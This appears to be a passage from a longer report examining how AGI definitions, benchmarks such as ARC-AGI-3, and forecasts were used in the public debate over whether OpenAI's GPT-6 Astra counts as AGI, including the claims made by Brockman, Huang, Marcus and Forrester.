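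Astra's result is good evidence that this weakness has largely gone. It's weaker evidence of high intelligence in Chollet's sense, because action counts measure experience but not priors. His 2019 paper advises against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes, and a model trained on much of the internet certainly has more. He counts only relevant knowledge, so knowing French history would be no advantage in a game without words, though knowing how thousands of video games work might be. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect everything that OpenAI used in training.

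The games also leave out most of what the capability frameworks require. A player never has to remember anything from one week to the next, understand speech, or work out what another person believes. The ability closest to what the games test in the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is on-the-spot reasoning, and full marks for it would have raised GPT-5's AGI Score only from 57% to 60%.

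Chollet suggested in 2019 that a machine that solved ARC might have broad cognitive abilities, because people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well on other cognitive tasks. He called this "highly speculative", and the correlation may not hold for machines. A better defence is that a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person could also learn social skills. This follows from the definition of AGI, but the games test only a small fraction of the skills a person can learn. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written after o3's success on ARC-AGI-1, questions whether ARC-AGI is a suitable measure of intelligence and outlines a broader benchmark.

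Even within the puzzles, it's uncertain how much a correct answer shows about what a system has learned. *PotARCin* (2026) returns to ARC-AGI-1 to examine whether a system that finds the right output has learned the rule well enough to apply it to closely related cases.

### What ARC Prize means by passing

As the tests became harder, the claims about passing them became more modest. In 2019 Chollet thought a human-level solver might be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. According to the description of his talk *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025), a high score does not show that a system is an AGI, and the benchmarks measure incremental progress. Under the foundation's criterion for beating ARC-AGI-3, a system must match human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games, on its first encounter with them. The foundation describes the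 series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, which changes as AI improves and therefore requires new versions.

Semafor reported the launch under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, a stronger claim than Chollet's own in the article, which was only that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress toward AGI. After Astra's result, ARC Prize repeated that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI and wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". This is consistent with its definition of AGI as a system that can learn any human skill. Such a system must be able to learn these games, but one that learns them may still be unable to learn other skills.

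The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, but its post on Astra gave no date or format. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) already uses the name ARC-AGI-4 for a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be much harder to score than the present games, in which each level ends in a fixed winning state and a computer can count the actions taken to reach it. Open-ended innovation has no fixed end point, so ARC Prize would first have to decide what makes one invention better than another.

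## How frameworks and benchmarks are used in public debate

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, whose games supplied the most quoted evidence, declined to make that claim, and Gary Marcus disputed it, although they all had much the same test results.

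### Benchmark scores as proof of arrival

OpenAI's written claim was more modest than Brockman's remark. In its announcement, OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". This is a claim about the test, and the 99.9% score supports it for one of the two harnesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contain no formal claim to have built AGI.

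Brockman also hedged. He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in remarks quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Headlines such as *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) left out most of this hedging.

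OpenAI's results table also makes the advance look larger than it was, because it compares Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that it changed two settings for Astra to better match real-world use. When both models use the standard harness, the gap shrinks from 92 points to 55, which is still a very large gain for one model generation.

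ARC Prize said it did not call Astra an AGI because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world". Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because AGI is general.

In spring 2026, when the best systems scored below 1%, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* presented the same games as a way to show that AGI had not been reached. Sceptics can hold this view and still deny that a high score would prove AGI, because the games test only one of many requirements, and failing that one can be enough to rule a system out. ARC Prize says it made this clear when it launched the test, before anyone had a good score.

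Marcus's first reaction to Astra was friendlier than his later exchange with Huang. According to the copy of his post in gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called the results impressive and his own judgment very tentative. He was especially pleased that Astra, while playing, wrote itself compact notes in a kind of algebra that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of this kind, and he felt vindicated.

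He raised two objections that bear on AGI. He said that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the new ability was, and he expected Astra to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended ones. Others can test both points. Evaluators could, for example, write games whose goals change halfway through or whose rules involve chance, and see whether Astra's scores drop.

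Some sceptical coverage went beyond its evidence. According to Live Science, researchers and benchmark creators were warning that Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization". In its own account of the higher score, ARC Prize mentions memory features (retained reasoning and the condensing of long histories) but no special prompts.

### Percentages as distances

When Dan Hendrycks announced the AGI Score in October 2025, he described GPT-4 as 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 as 58%, the total in the first version of the paper. The phrase "of the way" presents a count of points as a distance, which encourages readers to work out when AGI will arrive.

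GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't show how long the remaining progress will take. Someone who has nine of the ten documents for a visa is 90% of the way there by count, but the wait depends on how long the tenth document takes. GPT-5 had not improved at all over GPT-4 on abilities worth 30 of the 100 possible points. A breakthrough in lasting memory could add ten points within months, or developers could spend years on the problem and add none.

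The press has used the score more carefully than the announcement did. In March 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that GPT-5's score of 57% fell far short of a well-educated adult, and he did not use it to predict when AGI would arrive. However, the article was about Huang's claim that AGI already existed, and GPT-5 was by then seven months old. The score was good evidence that GPT-5 was not an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but weaker evidence about newer models, which they had not graded.

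Kahn also wrote that the key insight of Google DeepMind's 2026 framework was that today's models have jagged profiles, with some abilities above most people's and others far below. This may well be true, and GPT-5's ten scores in the 2025 paper support it. But the DeepMind paper, by Burnell and colleagues, profiles only hypothetical systems, so it provides a way to test the claim without measuring any current model.

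Other percentages have no test behind them. In spring 2026 Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had come, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. The headline attributed one executive's personal estimate to the company and gave only the lower figure. Brockman named no abilities, weights or pass marks. Because his estimate is an impression and GPT-5's 57% is a score on a graded test, the gap between them is not evidence of half a year of steady progress. In the same interview he said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%. This is a third kind of percentage, and he did not list the tasks.

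### Definitions as positions

Demis Hassabis sets a much higher standard than Brockman. In February 2026 he said that an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities humans have, and he proposed what became known as the Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge from before about 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

The test is useful because it requires a real discovery whose correct answer is known. It would be difficult to run, because a few pages of later physics left in the training data could reveal the answer. Much less text survives from before 1911 than a current model trains on, so a system might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Nearly all people would also fail the test. Hassabis seems to be comparing systems with the best of human achievement, whereas his own company's frameworks compare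 them with the median skilled adult or with a representative sample. A system could match people by those standards without being able to do what Einstein did.

The definition in OpenAI's charter requires a high degree of autonomy and the ability to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and whether physical work counts. Business Standard reported Astra's results alongside the definition. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows. These scores show progress toward doing such work unaided, but not that Astra outperforms people, because OpenAI's table includes no human scores for these tests and the tasks are not a representative sample of work across the economy.

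"Outperform" might also include cost. Astra needed fewer actions than people on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3, but the ARC Prize run in which it scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses, so an employer would probably get better value from people, at least until prices fall.

OpenAI's own leaders do not put much weight on the charter's wording. Days before the launch, chief executive Sam Altman reportedly complained that AGI was "very poorly defined" and said that it was, at best, marketing language of no relevance.

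Huang has said twice in six months that AGI has been achieved. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that it could do so now, and that "we've achieved AGI", but noted that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. He also put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. The two statements conflict on when AGI arrived unless he had changed his definition, and he gave no definition in September.

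Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus argue that claims of AGI's arrival succeed only by redefining the term. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply to an essay in *Nature*, they write that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, a meaning that stayed broadly stable for years. They say later writers weakened it to high benchmark scores or doing a large share of paid work.

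Sceptics are right that a set of benchmark scores falls short of the original meaning of AGI, but that meaning doesn't clearly favour them. In 1997, as Kahn recounts, Mark Gubrud wrote of systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, which is already close to defining AGI by the work a system can do. Semafor reported in spring 2026 that Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term, had said AGI was here, though he has no special authority over how others use the term now.

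### A definition with money attached

For several years, the meaning of AGI affected Microsoft's and OpenAI's rights. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but only up to the point of AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when OpenAI had reached that point. According to reporting by The Information that Kahn describes, the companies' 2023 contract defined AGI as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

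A profit test is easier to apply than "most economically valuable work" because accountants can measure profits, but, as Hendrycks and colleagues objected, it has little to do with cognitive ability. OpenAI was far from AGI by the profit test. Kahn reports that the company had $13 billion in revenue in 2025, used up $8 billion in cash and did not expect to break even until 2030. The word "could" still left the test open to dispute, since a company might claim that a new model was able to earn $100 billion long before it had done so.

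In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an improvement on letting one party decide, but their announcement did not include the criteria the panel would use. A panel member who favoured Hassabis's standard and one who favoured the charter's could have reached opposite verdicts on the same system.

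When asked at the Astra briefing whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it.

The end of the trigger made it easier for OpenAI to speak of an AGI era, because no panel now checks the claim. But it also removed motives created by the earlier terms, under which OpenAI could have gained from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it. OpenAI still has a company's ordinary interest in praising its product.

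No public authority has filled the gap. Constantin notes that the American pre-release review Brockman mentioned is voluntary and explicitly carries no power to approve a model, and that Europe has no check before release. Such reviews can address a specific danger, such as a model's ability to break into well-defended computers, without a finding on whether the model is an AGI.

### Forecasts of different things

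Forecasts of AGI for 2028, 2032 and 2050 were all circulating in the summer of 2026, but each was about a different event. The first two came from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events, and the third came from a panel of experts.

| Question | What has to happen | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test of a specified type, solves 90% of a set of pronoun puzzles, reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics and explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | August 2028 |
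| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound, assembles a detailed model car, and meets pass marks on an academic and a programming benchmark | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

The Metaculus dates are as of late July 2026. The third date is the experts' median in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026).

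The easiest of the three questions does not require lasting memory, planning over weeks or useful work. It also includes conditions that have little to do with ability. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and the contest that inspired the question's Turing test condition no longer runs. A model trained on most of the internet could have every skill on the list and still not settle the question, so forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will build and test a system under these rules. "AGI by 2028" is a poor summary of their forecast, because a system could meet the conditions without being generally intelligent or fail them for reasons unrelated to ability.

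The two Metaculus questions had about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters from the same website, so the four-year gap between their forecast dates probably comes mostly from their criteria. The model car task is the most likely cause because it needs a capable robot, whereas language models passed the academic benchmark's 90% mark long ago.

The 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 is harder to attribute to specific causes. The Institute's definition leaves out robots, which should make AGI come sooner, but it requires near-top performance in every office profession, which should make it come later. The Institute's forecast also came from different people, who answered a conditional question. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date if that happens. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half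 of 80%). An unconditional median would therefore fall after 2050, which would widen the gap with Metaculus.

The definition appears to matter a great deal, because two different groups nearly agreed when given the same one. The Institute put the experts' question to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and their median was 2047, only three years from the experts'. Metaculus users might still have disagreed with both groups, since they may expect faster progress. Giving one group of forecasters all three questions would test this.

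### Whether frameworks keep the goalposts still

People who doubt that AI has reached some milestone are often accused of moving the goalposts by demanding more each time a system does what they asked for. Hendrycks offered the AGI Score as a remedy. If people write down the criteria before the results come in, neither side can change them afterwards to get the answer it wants.

The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is a good example of how that helps. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, they list ten tasks and agree that success on eight by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of generality. If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it fails, Brundage gives $20,000. Judges whom both men accept will decide. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery,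 and using a separate system for each task would not count. When Huang made his claim, Marcus could refer to this list, and estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* nevertheless accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. The market research company points out that he also helped write the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and says he then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, some of which it considers closer to superintelligence. The dates don't support the charge that he raised the standard after Astra, since the bet is ten months older than the 2025 definition. But Forrester has a point about the difficulty of the tasks. By the bettors' count, ordinary adults could do four of them, two need an expert, and four test the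 limits of the most proficient people. AI must do eight to win, including at least two of the hardest four. A system that matched experts on everything except those four would lose the bet but could still be an AGI under the definition Marcus co-wrote. A loss would therefore be weak evidence that AGI has not arrived, although a win would be sound evidence that it has.

Forrester judged that Astra met criteria the firm had written in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. The first of its four stages, "competent" AGI, requires only effective work within one domain, under close supervision, on related tasks that last for days. A system could therefore reach this stage without the generality or autonomy in Forrester's definition.

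The scoring is also lenient. Forrester finds that Astra only just passes for learning, because it loses what it learns at the end of a run, and that its collaboration is unreliable. Forrester reports no test of work lasting several days. Its evidence for tool-building is the software libraries that Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3. It mentions them in the same sentence as the 62.7% score, but ARC Prize observed them in a different set-up, one that let Astra run its own code. Forrester also says that stage one came a year earlier than anybody had thought possible, although it had itself forecast a date between 2026 and 2030.

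Written criteria stopped Forrester from changing its standard after the result, as it says with some pride. They didn't stop it from choosing an easy standard beforehand or from grading generously. With enough frameworks in circulation, anyone can find one that gives the desired verdict:

| Standard | Written | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | 2018 | AGI reached in Brockman's personal view; no formal claim |
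| Ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage | 2024 | One or two met in Marcus's estimate; eight needed |
| Forrester's first stage | August 2025 | Met, according to Forrester |
| AGI Score | October 2025 | None by August 2026, when the website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 |

Authors also revise their criteria after publication. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks that had been on Marcus's earlier lists, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They later relaxed the task of turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The task now covers only proofs that build on existing formal libraries and requires success on 20 out of 20 papers. ARC Prize changed its human baseline after the release of ARC-AGI-3. These changes seem reasonable, but all of them made success easier for AI.

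Revising a framework or benchmark can change a verdict without anyone noticing. Maintainers can address this by numbering the versions, giving the reason for each change, and scoring old and new systems under both the old and new rules. Readers can then see how much of a rise or fall in scores comes from the revision. Any change to the weights in the AGI Score should follow the same steps.

### Interested parties

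Many of the people who set or apply these standards have something to gain. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang's post said that Astra had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. He had deleted an earlier post that gave the figure as 300,000. Researchers at Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI, wrote two of the three frameworks. A developer's framework could emphasise abilities in which its own models do well, or set a standard so high that no rival can claim to have met it first. Critics have interests too. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic to protect, and Forrester's article ends by offering clients a guidance session.

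None of this shows that a standard is wrong. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, for example, calls for private tasks and an independent audit, which would limit its authors' influence over the results. Readers can also inspect a published list of abilities for bias, which they can't do with a remark at a press briefing.

Outside verification works best for scores. ARC Prize ran Astra itself and published the result from both harnesses on launch day, so the 99.9% did not rest on OpenAI's word alone. Outsiders would have found the other figures harder to check. The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. OpenAI's announcement quotes the president of ARC Prize, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra a "meaningful step change", but ARC Prize says in its own post that this is not a claim of AGI. Someone who read only the announcement would have seen accurate praise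 from an independent tester but not the limit he and his colleagues put on it.

Marcus complained that enthusiasts had early access to Astra and sceptics did not. This matters because first impressions shape the headlines, and people who expect a system to fail are more likely to look for tasks it cannot do. A company that wanted others to believe its claim of AGI could let critics choose some of the tests before the launch and publish those results alongside its own.
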